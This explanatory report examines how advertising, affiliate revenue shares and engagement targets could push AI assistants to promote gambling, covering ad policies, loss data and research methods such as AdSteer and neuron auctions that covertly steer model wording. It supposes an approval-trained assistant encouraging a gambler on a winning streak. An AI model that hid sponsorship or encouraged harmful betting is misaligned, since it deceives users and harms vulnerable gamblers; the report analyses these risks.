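# Commercial pressure on AI assistants to promote gambling and other addictive products

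## AI assistants, how they earn money, and what makes a product addictive

An AI assistant, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT or Google's Gemini, is a computer system that people talk to for information, advice or help with tasks. Running one is expensive and most users pay nothing, so the companies behind the largest assistants have begun to earn money from advertisers and shops as well as from subscribers. Some advertisers sell habit-forming products. Gambling is the clearest example. It is legal in many countries, its sellers advertise widely, and it ruins a minority of the people who take it up. A company that earns more whenever users click, buy or come back has a financial reason to let its assistant encourage such habits. This does not establish that assistants actually do so, and much of the relevant research concerns other products.

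### How an assistant produces an answer

An AI assistant is built on a language model, a program that takes in text and computes a likely continuation, one word or part of a word at a time. Its developer trains it first on a very large body of writing and then on examples and ratings of good replies, which is why the continuation reads like an answer.

The text that goes into the model usually has three parts. The first is the system prompt, which holds standing instructions from the deployer, the company that runs the assistant. Users normally do not see this prompt, which might set a tone, forbid certain subjects or list products to mention. The second is the conversation so far, sometimes with notes saved from earlier chats. For questions about products or current facts, the software may also search the web and add passages from the pages it finds, a step engineers call retrieval. *Google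 AI Mode is getting more ads* (Sood, 2026) describes how Google's AI Mode, the conversational version of Google Search, draws on different websites in this way.

The model then processes all of this as a single run of text. Training makes it tend to follow the system prompt and treat web pages only as information, but does not guarantee that it will. The user sees only the question and the reply, perhaps with some links. If the reply names a product, the user cannot directly tell whether the cause was the training, the system prompt or a web page written to sell it.

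The developer of a model and the deployer of an assistant are often different firms. OpenAI, Google and others sell access to their models through an application programming interface (API), which lets one program call another. A bank, a tipster site or a betting company can add its own system prompt, so statements about ChatGPT or Gemini do not apply to every assistant that runs on the same models.

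### Where the money comes from

The simplest source of revenue is the subscription. ChatGPT's Go tier cost $8 a month when it reached the United States in January 2026, but TechSpot reported that roughly 95 per cent of weekly users were still on the free tier. When users pay a fixed fee, an extra conversation uses the deployer's computing time and brings in no direct revenue, although frequent users are presumably more likely to renew. Businesses also pay, either for company accounts or according to how much they use the API.

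Labelled adverts change that calculation, because each additional conversation is another chance to show one. OpenAI began testing them in the United States in February 2026, for logged-in adults on the Free and Go tiers. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the company chooses an advert by matching advertisers' submissions to the topic of the conversation, the user's past chats and their past interactions with adverts. For example, someone researching recipes may see an advert for meal kits. The advert is labelled "sponsored" and appears separately from the answer.

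EconoTimes' *OpenAI Keeps ChatGPT Ads Outside Its Answer Generation System* (2026) reports that OpenAI also selects adverts outside the system that writes the reply. Software turns the conversation into search queries and embeddings (lists of numbers that represent its content) and looks for matching adverts. A language model trained for the purpose interprets the chat and suggests adverts. Under this design, an advertiser buys a place beside the answer but has no control over its wording.

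Google places its adverts closer to the text. In May 2026, MediaPost's *Google 'Sponsored' Ads Emerge In AI Mode* described a paid listing labelled "Sponsored" in the middle of an AI Mode response, among the unpaid recommendations. In the United States, Google is also adding adverts to follow-up questions. In Sood's example, a person who asks about laptops and then narrows the request to models under $1,000 could see an advert at the second step too.

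Another Google format, Direct Offers, lets a business show a tailored deal to a shopper who is ready to buy without changing what it offers everyone else. In *What to expect in digital advertising and commerce in 2026*, Srinivasan (2026) presents it as a tool for brands and says loyalty benefits and product bundles will follow. The gambling equivalent would be an inducement, such as a free bet, bonus or deposit match, that rewards a person for gambling. This comparison is an inference from the format, as Srinivasan does not discuss betting.

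An affiliate is a third party that a seller pays for sending it customers. Some contracts pay a flat referral fee for each customer who signs up or makes a deposit. Some betting contracts instead pay a revenue share, which is a percentage of what the customer loses. At 30 per cent, the affiliate earns £300 from a customer who loses £1,000 and nothing from one who stops after a small win. A company that deploys an AI assistant could in principle act as an affiliate.

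AI companies can also earn money from purchases made in the chat. eCommerceNews New Zealand reported that, from late January 2026, OpenAI would take 4 per cent of each sale Shopify merchants made through ChatGPT's built-in checkout. OpenAI later dropped its checkout initiative, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Shifts ChatGPT Business Push to Discovery After Discontinuing Checkout Initiative* (2026). In November it announced a newer product that lets AI agents (software that carries out tasks for a user) pay for things once the user approves (OpenAI, *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet*, 2026). OpenAI initially takes no cut of those payments, according to CNBC, as cited in Owen's *What ChatGPT Wallet means for OpenAI's revenue* (2026). For now, completed sales are a weaker source of pressure on ChatGPT than OpenAI's January plans suggested.

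Payment for data or partnerships is the least visible of these sources. A partner may pay for access to users or bring in its own advertisers. Hale (2026) reported in *More ads are coming to ChatGPT as Amazon signs new OpenAI deal* that Amazon's advertisers can now buy space in ChatGPT under a deal with OpenAI. Conversations also have commercial value. Privacy International's *From chatbots to adbots*, from November 2024, warned that chat logs can hold a lot of personal detail, including health worries, that would help advertisers target people. OpenAI says that its advertisers see no chats and receive only totals, such as the number of views and clicks. But the system that picks the adverts still reads the chats, which might mention a person's gambling debts.

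### How many people this reaches

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries* (October 2026) reports that ChatGPT has more than 1.2 billion weekly users, and that its advertising business has over 100,000 advertisers and spans 89 countries. The user figure includes subscribers on ad-free plans and people in countries without adverts, so the audience for adverts is smaller, but it is probably still in the hundreds of millions because most users are on the free tier.

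AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users by May 2026, according to Mohan's *How AI Mode is changing the way people search in the U.S.* (2026). Google showed adverts in AI Mode mainly in the United States until October, when it extended them to ten more countries, including India, Nigeria and Australia. The separate Gemini app reached a billion monthly users in August, according to Google's *More than 1 billion people are using the Gemini app every month* (2026). Many people use more than one of these products, so adding the totals would count some people more than once.

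Search Engine Journal reported in February 2026 that Google had kept adverts out of the Gemini app and that its executives had twice in two months denied plans for them. The same article said that Anthropic, which makes the Claude assistant, was marketing its refusal to run adverts. In December, Dosi (2026) reported in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni* that a Google DeepMind job advert had revealed plans for Gemini adverts based on users' conversations.

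ChatGPT's advertising revenue is growing quickly from a low base. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) put it at $1 billion a year at the end of August. EconoTimes' *Sarah Friar Says ChatGPT Ads Reached $3 Billion Annualized Run Rate* (2026) reports that by early December Friar, OpenAI's finance chief, cited $3 billion, up from $2 billion before the holidays. These figures are run rates, which scale recent sales up to a full year, and the latest one follows the Cyber Monday shopping spike.

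### Problem gambling

Problem gambling is gambling that damages a person's finances, health or relationships. The clinical diagnosis at the severe end is gambling disorder. Under the American Psychiatric Association's manual, the DSM-5, a clinician looks for at least four of nine signs within twelve months:

- needing to stake more for the same excitement
- restlessness or irritability when cutting down
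- repeated failed attempts to stop
- preoccupation with gambling
- gambling when distressed
- returning to win back losses
- lying about the extent of it
- putting a relationship, job or education at risk
- relying on other people for money

Since 2013 the manual has grouped the disorder with addictions to alcohol and other drugs.

Surveys mostly use a questionnaire instead, the Problem Gambling Severity Index (PGSI). It has nine questions, each worth 0 to 3 points, and a total of 8 or more counts as problem gambling. In the Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain* for 2025, 2.4 per cent of adults, or about 1.3 million people, reached that score. The share was 4.0 per cent among those who had gambled in the past year and 10.4 per cent among gamblers aged 18 to 24. The Commission, which regulates gambling in Britain, gathered answers from 20,775 adults, whom it had invited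 to respond online.

Other surveys give lower numbers. SBC News (2026) reported that the National Health Service's survey for England found a rate of about 1 per cent in 2024, compared with the Commission's 2.7 per cent. The Commission cites research that found much of the gap between online and in-person surveys arises because people under-report to an interviewer. But an online survey about gambling may also attract keener gamblers than average, which would raise its figure. A fair estimate is between 1 and 3 per cent of adults.

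Most people who gamble are not in trouble. The Gambling Commission found that 78 per cent of gamblers feel positive or neutral about their gambling. An assistant asked about odds is usually dealing with someone who is not in trouble, but it may not be able to tell from the question when someone is.

Loss-chasing means continuing to bet, often with larger stakes, to recover money already lost. If a game keeps 4 per cent of stakes on average, a person who is £100 down and stakes another £500 to get even should expect to lose a further £20. Sometimes the person wins the money back, which helps to sustain the habit, but sometimes they end up several hundred pounds down and have a bigger loss to chase.

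Faster games increase a gambler's losses. The expected loss per hour is the average stake, times the fraction the game keeps, times the number of bets per hour. British rules require each spin on an online slot machine to last at least 2.5 seconds, which allows up to 1,440 spins an hour. At £1 a spin, with the game keeping 4 per cent, the expected loss is £57.60 an hour. A weekly lottery that keeps half of all stakes offers far worse odds, but a player who buys one £2 ticket a week loses only £1 a week on average. Fast games also leave players little time to reconsider, and games on a phone are available at any hour.

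The survey data fit this account but don't prove it. The Gambling Commission found that problem gambling was at least five times as common among people who played online slots or casino games as among past-year gamblers in general. But people who already have a problem may seek out fast games, and many of them play several kinds. Players of different games also differ in other ways. The Gambling Commission's *Gambling Survey for Great Britain Year 2 topic report* (2025) found that people whose only weekly gambling is on lottery draws tend to be older, married home-owners.

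### Which products count as addictive

An addictive product is one that a minority of users consume compulsively, against their own considered interest, and that the seller profits from. Casino games, especially online slots, easily fit this definition. Sports bets do too, although the risk depends on the type of bet. Bets placed during a match can settle within minutes and prompt the bettor to place another, while a bet on Saturday's result takes longer to settle.

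Prediction markets are harder to classify. They are exchanges where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, and their defenders value the prices as forecasts. American federal regulators treat them as derivatives markets, but for the person trading, a contract on tonight's game is close to a bet on it. Betting in person on non-sports events, such as elections and television shows, is an older form of the same wager. In the British survey, problem gambling was ten times as common among people who placed such bets as among all past-year gamblers. This hints at some risk, but the figure reflects who places these bets in person and is weak evidence about users of online exchanges.

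Loot boxes, packages of random items sold inside video games, offer uncertain rewards as slot machines do, and heavy buyers tend to score higher on problem-gambling questionnaires. Those surveys cannot establish whether buying loot boxes leads to gambling problems or the reverse. Alcohol fits the definition well. Nicotine more than meets it, since dependence is common among regular smokers and not confined to a minority. Rapid speculative trading with borrowed money also belongs on the list, as with some cryptocurrency and short-dated options trading, but putting savings into an index fund does not.

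Companion apps, which offer conversation with a simulated friend or partner, are an unusual case because the assistant is itself the product. Some users describe their use as compulsive, but the main diagnostic manuals do not list this as a disorder. Research on these apps is mostly relevant to engagement optimisation, which means training or designing a product to increase measures such as time spent, return visits or user approval.

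Payday loans fall outside the definition. These small, short-term, high-interest loans can trap people in repeated borrowing, but usually because they are short of cash, not because they crave the loan. Payday loans matter here because they are the closest product to gambling that researchers have tested in sponsorship experiments. Gambling can also lead people to borrow. In the British survey, 5.8 per cent of past-year gamblers had used savings or borrowed money because of their gambling.

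### Three routes to harm

Suppose a user asks an assistant where to bet on tonight's match, and a particular betting company appears on the screen. The company could be there because it paid for placement, because payment influenced the assistant's answer, or because an unpaid answer repeated marketing from the web.

With paid placement, a company buys a labelled advert beside the assistant's answer, and the answer itself stays the same. The label gives the user a chance to discount the advert. Any harm comes from exposure and timing, as with a betting advert on television, although an advert beside an assistant's answer can also respond to what the user has just typed. Deployers can prevent this by refusing the advertiser or the subject. Google has said that it shows no adverts on gambling queries in AI Overviews, the summaries in its search results, according to Search Engine Roundtable's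 *Google Expands Ads In AI Overviews To More Countries*.

A sponsored recommendation is advice that favours a product because its seller pays the deployer. The deployer might write the preference into the system prompt, train the model towards it, or rank the sponsor's pages higher in retrieval. The user may see no label and take the advice as neutral. Commercial incentives can also distort advice without a sponsor. If a deployer trains its model to win approval and return visits, the model may learn to encourage a user who describes a winning streak, and the betting company gains a customer without paying the deployer.

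The unpaid route needs no commercial deal with the deployer. Affiliates publish reviews and rankings of betting sites, the assistant's software retrieves them, and the model condenses them into a recommendation. The affiliate's disclosure may be lost in the process. Such disclosures are common on ordinary pages. Sood's article about AI Mode adverts, for example, appears on a site with a notice that its affiliate links may earn it a commission. Neither a ban on adverts in the assistant nor a rule against sponsored recommendations would stop unpaid promotion, because the deployer has received nothing. Preventing it depends on which pages the software retrieves and how the model treats them.

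## Theory: why payment and engagement targets could tilt advice

### Weighing payment against benefit

A deployer that sells recommendations gives up some benefit to its users in return for money. A simple rule describes the trade. Of all the answers available, the system picks the one with the highest value of

U + w × P

where U is the benefit to the user, P is the payment the deployer can expect from that answer, and w is the weight it puts on payment.

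Suppose a user writes that they have lost £300 this week and asks which betting site has the best welcome bonus. One betting company pays the deployer £100 for each new customer, and 4 per cent of users would join that company after reading a comparison, against 12 per cent after a direct recommendation. The payments below are calculated from these assumed figures, and the benefit scores are invented.

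| Answer | Benefit to user | Expected payment | Score at w = 0 | Score at w = 0.75 | Score at w = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests a break and names no site | 10 | £0 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Compares several licensed sites | 8 | £4 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Recommends the paying site and its bonus | 0 | £12 | 0 | 9 | 18 |

The system gives the best answer for the user when w is below 0.5, gives the comparison when w is between 0.5 and 1, and promotes the site that pays when w is above 1. It switches between any two answers when w equals the benefit lost divided by the payment gained. A real model's word choice is partly random, so its behaviour would probably shift more smoothly.

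If two betting sites would serve a user about equally well, an assistant that gives even a tiny weight to payment will name the one that pays more. It should take a much larger weight to change its advice from taking a break to placing a bet. The higher the payment, the less weight is needed to change the advice. A contract that pays more for certain users therefore makes biased advice to them more likely, provided the system can recognise them.

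*LLM Advertisement based on Neuron Auctions* (Yun, Xu and colleagues, 2026) already proposes an objective of this kind, setting advert prices to maximise advertisers' payments plus a weight times the estimated quality of the answer. Raising the weight protects the user. But a language model estimates quality by scoring whether the reply is helpful, coherent and responsive, and a fluent tip for a bad bet might score well.

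The rule describes what a deployer would want, but a model that is only told about a commission may not act on it. *Just Ask for a Table* (2026) reports that raising the commission from 1 to 20 per cent changed an older OpenAI model's rate of sponsored recommendations by at most 7 percentage points.

### What affiliate contracts reward

Suppose a deployer refers 100 people to a betting company. Over a year, five of them lose £8,000 each and the other 95 lose £100 each, a total of £49,500. A 30 per cent revenue share pays the deployer £14,850, of which £12,000 comes from the five. A flat fee of £100 per referral pays £10,000, however much the customers lose.

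Under the revenue share, the deployer earns £2,400 from each heavy loser and £30 from each light one. If the assistant persuaded the five heavy losers not to gamble, the deployer would lose 81 per cent of its income. The deployer also earns money from them only while they keep losing, so it still has a financial interest in what the assistant tells them six months later.

The flat fee pays the deployer as much for a customer who quits the day after depositing as for one who loses heavily. This gives the deployer an incentive to get as many people as possible to make a first deposit, including people who had no plan to gamble. A deployer that expected to refer only light gamblers would prefer the flat fee, since the 95 light gamblers would bring in £9,500 in fees but only £2,850 in revenue share.

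Even flat fees depend somewhat on how much players lose. IREV's *Affiliate payout models in online gambling*, a software vendor's guide, gives a typical range of $50 to $400 per player and says the fee varies with the player's lifetime value. A betting company that finds an affiliate's customers leaving early will presumably offer that affiliate less next time.

The large affiliates mostly use revenue-share contracts. Better Collective, a listed company based in Copenhagen, sent betting companies 305,000 new depositing customers in the last quarter of 2025, 73 per cent of them on revenue-share contracts. Its *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes a focus on "attracting fewer but higher-value customers for its partners". The revenue-share proportion rose to 77 per cent in the first quarter of 2026, according to its *Q1 report 2026* (2026). At Acroud, a smaller listed affiliate, revenue share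 brought in about 84 per cent of quarterly revenue and flat fees 6 per cent (iGB Affiliate's *Acroud ends FY25 with revenue surge yet margins dip on investment*).

In the United States, by contrast, flat fees are the default, according to Track360's *DraftKings Affiliate Program*, another vendor's guide. It reports fees of $100 to $500 per first-time depositor, or a revenue share of 20 to 35 per cent for established partners. Vendors' figures are rough, but by those figures the terms in the example fall within the normal range.

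In September 2025 the affiliate Better Collective launched Playbook, an AI tool that lets people explore, build and place bets through a conversation. In May 2026 the company announced that Playbook was sending millions of bets a week to its partners (Better Collective, 2026). It says it works only with licensed betting companies, and it also sells software that detects risky play. The firm now combines the business model in the example with a conversational betting tool, though nothing here shows that its contracts influence which bets Playbook suggests.

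### How concentrated betting losses are

The example depends on a few people losing most of the money. Forrest and McHale (2024), in *The Dependence of Online Gambling Businesses on High-Spending Customers*, checked this with records from 139,152 accounts at seven companies in Britain for the year to June 2019. They ranked customers by the total they staked and calculated what share of the companies' revenue (stakes minus winnings) came from those who staked the most.

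| Product | Top 1% of customers | Top 5% | Top 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| All online gambling | 37.4% | 66.9% | 89.2% |
| Sports betting | 34.9% | 64.8% | 87.8% |
| Horse and dog racing | 52.3% | 77.7% | 91.0% |
| Online slots | 40.7% | 69.9% | 90.4% |
| Virtual casino games | 59.8% | 81.7% | 93.7% |
| Bingo | 34.2% | 61.4% | 82.8% |

The bottom half of customers supplied 0.5 per cent of revenue. Many businesses rely on their best customers, but usually less heavily. Forrest and McHale cite an average of 67 per cent of revenue from the top fifth across 339 American companies. Rose (2026), in *New Study*, summarises newer research on 926,086 online gamblers in six countries, which found that the top fifth in the United States placed 95 per cent of the money bet. That figure measures stakes, not losses, so it is not directly comparable with the revenue shares.

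The worked example is somewhat too extreme. Its top 5 per cent account for 81 per cent of losses, against 67 per cent in the British data, and it has too many heavy losers. GGB News' *U.K. Study*, which covers the same British accounts, reports that 0.7 per cent of betting accounts and 1.2 per cent of gaming accounts lost £5,000 over the year. An affiliate that seeks out higher-value customers might refer a larger share of heavy losers than this.

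People who both bet and played casino-style games made up a quarter of the accounts and 55 per cent of revenue. They lost £602 each on average, compared with £135 for those who only bet. A deployer paid a share of revenue could therefore earn more if its assistant moved football bettors on to slots, although people who do both may lose more because they were already keener gamblers.

Many people who spend heavily on gambling do not have a gambling problem. *Gambling consumption and harm*, a systematic review, describes a study in which people with problem gambling were 2.8 per cent of gamblers and accounted for 18.8 per cent of spending. Of the biggest spenders, who were 4.2 per cent of gamblers and provided half the money, 29 per cent had a gambling problem. A revenue share pays the same for referring people who can afford their losses as for referring people who can't, and the second group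 makes up a far larger share of high spenders than of gamblers in general.

### How payment gets into an answer

The simplest way to show adverts in an AI assistant is in a labelled slot, as ChatGPT and Google's AI Mode already do. Ji, Xu and Feng (2026) note in *Monetizing Intelligence* that Google uses both the query and the generated answer to select adverts for AI Overviews, and that Microsoft uses signals from the conversation in Copilot. Even with a labelled slot, the deployer has an interest in answers that lead towards subjects whose adverts pay well.

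A deployer could almost as easily add one line to the system prompt telling the model to mention a particular betting company first, and it is hard for outsiders to count how many do. The method is crude, however. *AdSteer* (Lin, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) notes that the model still generates the advert's wording, so it may alter or omit the sponsor's name.

Other designs sell influence over the text itself. In a token auction, advertisers bid to supply each successive word, or part of a word, in the reply. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026) object in *Ad Insertion in LLM-Generated Responses* that repeated bidding slows the reply, that it can expose private conversations to the bidders, and that readers may find blended adverts hard to recognise.

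They propose an alternative in which the model first writes an answer without adverts. Advertisers bid in advance on broad categories such as hotels or airlines, and software then inserts their pre-written, labelled adverts where the category fits the surrounding text. In a simulation with 100,000 advertisers and 100 possible positions, the auction took about 1.25 seconds on a laptop. If that speed holds up in practice, a deployer can't justify blending adverts into its prose by saying that labelled adverts are too slow.

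AdSteer changes the probabilities of words as the model writes. It matches the user's question to adverts and loads the sponsors' names. Once the model starts writing one of those names on its own, AdSteer raises the probability of the word pieces that would complete it. A bias of size b multiplies the odds of a piece by e to the power b, so a bias of 2 raises a 5 per cent chance to about 28 per cent. A small trained network sets the bias at each step and gradually reduces it, so that the sentence still reads naturally.

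The training reward in AdSteer is the commercial value of the names that appear, plus a score for how natural they are, minus a penalty for departing from the model's usual word probabilities. No term measures whether the product suits the user. The penalty protects the user only indirectly, if at all, by keeping the advert close to what the model might have written anyway.

In a neuron auction, advertisers pay to change the model's internal activity. Yun and colleagues look for the internal units whose activity most strongly promotes a given brand, then multiply that activity while the model writes. An advertiser picks from a menu of prices, and a higher price buys more amplified units and a stronger tendency to recommend the brand. The prompt stays the same, so an investigator who obtained it would see no sign of the promotion.

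Token auctions, AdSteer and neuron auctions are research proposals, and there is no public evidence that a large assistant uses any of them. Ad slots are in use, and promoting products through a system prompt requires no new technology. The examples in these papers involve products such as hotels and writing software, but the methods would also allow a betting company to bid.

### When more use means less benefit

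Advice can go wrong even if payment doesn't influence the deployer. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) studies a platform that wants to help its users but can observe only how long they stay. The paper treats each user as two decision-makers, one impulsive and one reflective.

The user works through a series of items, such as posts or videos. After each one there is a probability p that the impulsive self moves straight on to the next. Otherwise the considered self decides. It gains v from each item until it has had enough, and after each item it wants to go on with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever the person would otherwise be doing. For someone who decides to visit, this gives

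expected benefit = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

The first part of each formula covers the time when the person is still interested on reflection, and the second covers the time when only impulse keeps them there.

If v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, the average visit without any impulsive pull lasts 10 items and yields a benefit of 10. At p = 0.8 the visit lasts 14 items and the benefit falls to 6, and at p = 0.9 it lasts 19 items and the benefit falls to 1. At p = 10/11 the visit lasts 20 items and the benefit is zero. If p is any higher, the considered self doesn't visit. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that in general, if only the pull varies, the setting that produces the longest visits leaves users with no benefit.

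Better content can produce the same visit length. With p = 0 and q = 0.95, the user also stays for 20 items but gains 20. A platform that looks only at visit length cannot tell the two cases apart. In the payment rule, w is zero and the error is in how the company measures U. A developer that trains an assistant on user approval could make a similar mistake.

Kleinberg and colleagues had social media in mind, so applying their model to an assistant that discusses betting is an inference. Gambling may well be worse than the model suggests. An unwanted extra bet takes up time, like an unwanted extra video, but it also costs money. The model also assumes that users correctly predict how a visit will go and stay away when it isn't worth it. But repeated failure to stop is one of the diagnostic signs of gambling disorder, and a person who underestimates how hard it is to stop will keep returning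 even when the visits aren't worth it.

Becker and Murphy (1988), in *A Theory of Rational Addiction*, take nearly the opposite view. They argue that even strong addictions are usually rational, meaning that the person has stable preferences and plans ahead. They call a good addictive to someone if consuming more of it now raises that person's later consumption, and they list gambling as addictive to some people. In their model, the addict weighs the full price, which is the market price plus the money value of future harm, and consumes anyway.

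If an assistant's suggestions double someone's betting, Becker and Murphy's theory implies that the person, if accurately informed, has considered the later harm and still prefers to bet. Under Kleinberg and colleagues' theory, the extra bets may do the person nothing but harm. Self-exclusion schemes such as GamStop support the second theory, since people whose plans stayed consistent over time would have little reason to block their own future gambling.

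Becker and Murphy explain how past use changes what a person wants later. Kleinberg and colleagues acknowledge that the newer model leaves this out. In Becker and Murphy's theory, a habit can have a tipping point, below which consumption falls to nothing and above which it grows to a high level. A single free bet could therefore greatly affect someone near the tipping point but hardly affect most people. Becker and Murphy also argue that anxiety and tension can set off an addiction, and people often tell assistants about these troubles. Misleading advice is a problem under either theory, because even a rational gambler needs to know the true price of gambling.

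### What might hold a deployer back

*Learning with Conflicts of Interest* (2026), a game-theoretic study of providers whose aims differ from their users', starts from the premise that people stop using a system if its recommendations become too biased, so providers and users keep some interests in common. That should restrain large general assistants most. A gambling scandal could cost OpenAI far more in lost advertising from other companies than betting companies would pay. The restraint should be weaker for a tipster site with a chatbot, because betting commissions may be nearly all its income.

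Reputation also discourages biased advice only if users notice the bias, which is hard in gambling because people sometimes win on poor tips and usually lose even on sensible ones. In the affiliate example, 95 of the 100 customers lost only £100 and might be quite happy with the assistant.

Labelling adverts can even make users trust an honest deployer less. Ji and colleagues cite an experiment in which an advertising disclosure on a product that users had asked for reduced their trust in the AI. If hidden promotion doesn't reduce trust in the same way, companies that hide it gain a reputational advantage over those that disclose it. In a survey of 48 people by Xu and colleagues, 65 per cent called adverts in AI answers unacceptable, and many worried that they would fail to spot promotions. But the sample is small, and stated dislike is a poor guide to whether people will leave.

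Subscription income removes the direct link between advice and payment from sellers, at least on plans without adverts. This protects only subscribers, and people who have spent their money on gambling are probably less likely than average to subscribe. Renewals can also depend on frequent use, which brings back the measurement problem in Kleinberg's model.

Selling plans both with and without adverts can also reduce quality. In a model by Ji and colleagues, a monopolist that does this makes its middle plans worse so that it can charge more for the advert-free one. Some users of the free service still gain, because advertising pays for a service they would otherwise not get, and consumers as a group can do best under a moderate limit on adverts rather than a complete ban. These results support allowing advertising in general, but they give little support to gambling adverts, since a deployer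 can refuse those and keep the rest.

Competition helps if people can compare assistants and switch to one without adverts, such as Claude. Someone choosing calmly, with the coming year in mind, may want an assistant that discourages betting, but halfway through a losing evening may open whichever app offers a tip. Rivals also compete for advertisers' money, and one that accepts it can offer a more generous free service. Competition could make the problem worse if companies judge their assistants by time spent or return visits.

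A deployer that cares only about money will hide a sponsorship if the gain exceeds the legal penalty multiplied by the chance of getting caught. In the affiliate example, the gain was £14,850 for every 100 customers. With a 1 per cent chance of detection, the penalty would have to exceed £1.485 million per 100 customers to make concealment unprofitable.

Xu and colleagues quote the US Federal Trade Commission's policy that adverts are deceptive if they mislead consumers into thinking they are independent or impartial. A large company with named executives, internal records and possible whistleblowers has reason to take that policy seriously. The threat of enforcement is weaker for a small deployer that works with unlicensed sites from another country. It is also weaker where the bias comes from training or amplified units, because a single reply can't prove bias. An investigator would need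 to ask the system the same questions many times, with and without the sponsor, and compare the answers.

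## Company documents: which advertising and partnerships are allowed

A deployer can remove one incentive to promote gambling by refusing to sell gambling adverts, as OpenAI currently does in ChatGPT. Google keeps gambling adverts out of its AI-written summaries but sells them elsewhere on the same page. Anthropic sells no adverts in Claude. Most of these rules cover only adverts that the deployer sells, and a betting business can reach an assistant's users in other ways.

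### OpenAI's ban on gambling adverts

OpenAI's *Ad policies* (2026), last updated on 20 November, restricts both what advertisers may sell and where their adverts may appear. It bans adverts for anything that involves "wagering money on games of chance, skill, or uncertain outcomes", including casinos, sports betting, lotteries and poker sites with cash prizes. It also says that conversations about gambling are unsuitable for any advert, so someone asking ChatGPT for betting tips should not see adverts even for unrelated products such as meal kits.

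The placement rule is stricter for gambling than for drinking or smoking, which it covers only if the user asks for instructions or promotion. OpenAI also keeps adverts out of conversations where someone reveals serious financial hardship. But a passing mention of a sensitive subject does not necessarily block adverts, so a chat about a weekend in Las Vegas might still carry them.

OpenAI may accept adverts for hotel stays, travel or entertainment at a casino resort as long as gambling is not the focus. The page an advert links to has to meet the same standard, so a room offer that led to a page of free slot-machine credits should fail the review. These adverts can still bring guests into a building with a casino, where the resort may hope to make money from them.

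OpenAI may also accept ads for digital games without real-money wagering or cash prizes. This seems to allow games that people can still spend real money on, such as social casino games, which imitate slots or poker but pay out nothing of value, and video games that sell loot boxes.

The rules also exclude some useful adverts. OpenAI doesn't accept adverts from government bodies, even for public service announcements, or adverts for debt assistance. A public health agency therefore cannot buy space in ChatGPT for a gambling helpline, and the placement rule would keep any helpline's advert out of the conversations where it might help most.

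Automated systems do most of the checking, with some human review. In *OpenAI's New Business Model*, the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights asks how a language model could reliably recognise a sensitive topic among billions of personal questions. Suppose a user writes that they need $2,000 by Friday and their partner must not find out. They may be hiding a gambling loss, but they have not mentioned betting. OpenAI may approve adverts for personal loans, so this user could see one if the software does not recognise the hardship.

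### Brokerages and event contracts

OpenAI may also approve American brokerages case by case. Some of them sell event contracts, which are traded on prediction markets. Robinhood offers them through the exchanges Kalshi and ForecastEX, and its site has a page titled *Will OpenAI raise the cost of ChatGPT this year?* There is no clear public evidence that Robinhood or any other seller of event contracts advertises in ChatGPT.

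OpenAI's advertising policy does not mention prediction markets, but its ban on wagering appears to cover them. Someone who pays 59 cents for a contract worth $1 if France beats Spain is staking money on an uncertain outcome. Fortune (2026) describes a continuing legal fight over whether sports contracts are federally regulated financial products or gambling under state law. Kalshi and Polymarket, the two largest exchanges, are spending heavily on celebrity advertising.

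OpenAI says it may reject companies whose main business falls in a prohibited category, which would probably exclude Kalshi. A brokerage that mostly sells shares could still comply with every rule by advertising share trading and linking to a page that doesn't mention event contracts. New customers might then find sports contracts in the same app. OpenAI's list of permitted financial products also has a single entry for investing services and brokerages, which doesn't distinguish index funds from rapid trading in short-dated options.

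### How OpenAI's rules have loosened

OpenAI published the first version of the policy in March 2026. In April it stopped blocking adverts by default in conversations about medical, legal and financial advice. In July it set out which health and financial products it might accept adverts for, and in August it began allowing adverts for legal services in the United States. Approved American advertisers can now advertise ten kinds of financial product, including credit cards and mortgages, and nine kinds of health product or service.

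None of the changes that OpenAI lists concerns gambling, and the company describes gambling adverts as "currently disallowed". It also uses "currently" for alcohol, tobacco and political adverts, so the word is not evidence of a plan for betting in particular. But OpenAI does "expect to expand eligible categories over time" across its advertising programme, depending on better safeguards and review systems. Finance is a better guide to how gambling adverts might be allowed, because OpenAI has opened that regulated industry by approving advertisers individually and sometimes asking for proof of a licence. It could admit licensed betting companies in the same way if it decided that the money was worth the damage to its reputation.

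### Google's rules for search and AI answers

Google sells gambling adverts in many countries but excludes them from the summary in AI Overviews. According to Google's *About ads and AI Overviews*, ordinary search adverts still compete in the usual auction for the space above and below the summary in more than 200 markets. A certified betting company therefore cannot advertise inside the summary but may advertise directly above or below it.

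That page does not cover AI Mode. PPC Land (2026), a trade news site, reports that Google excluded gambling adverts there too, along with finance and healthcare. But in May 2026 a Google employee confirmed in a LinkedIn comment that Google was testing healthcare adverts in AI Mode and AI Overviews in the United States. In July, Google's help page still listed healthcare as excluded. Google might be just as slow to update its public documents if it began testing gambling adverts.

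The healthcare test initially accepted only adverts without text disclaimers. On the same terms, a betting advert could not carry its addiction warning as a text disclaimer. Google's *Gambling and games policy*, which covers adverts that buyers place on other companies' websites and apps, already lets American betting companies put the warning on the page the advert links to instead, where users who don't click would not see it.

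Google has both tightened and relaxed its general gambling rules this year. Since March, Google's *Update to Gambling and Games Policy* (2026) has required advertisers to have a good compliance record to get certified. But Google also announced that it would drop the certification step in 37 markets from 10 August in its channel for other companies' websites, according to PPC Land.

Google treats event contracts separately. In January 2026, PPC Land reported, it began accepting adverts for them in the United States from federally regulated exchanges and brokerages. Its *Prediction Markets* policy requires certification and excludes affiliates, tip sites and anything that local law defines as gambling. The policy originally excluded Nevada, and Search Engine Roundtable reported that Google added Michigan and New York in July. Kalshi, a federally regulated exchange, can therefore apply to advertise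 on Google in Texas but not in New York, and probably cannot advertise in ChatGPT anywhere. Google excludes both gambling and finance adverts from AI Overviews, so Kalshi's adverts should not appear there under either classification.

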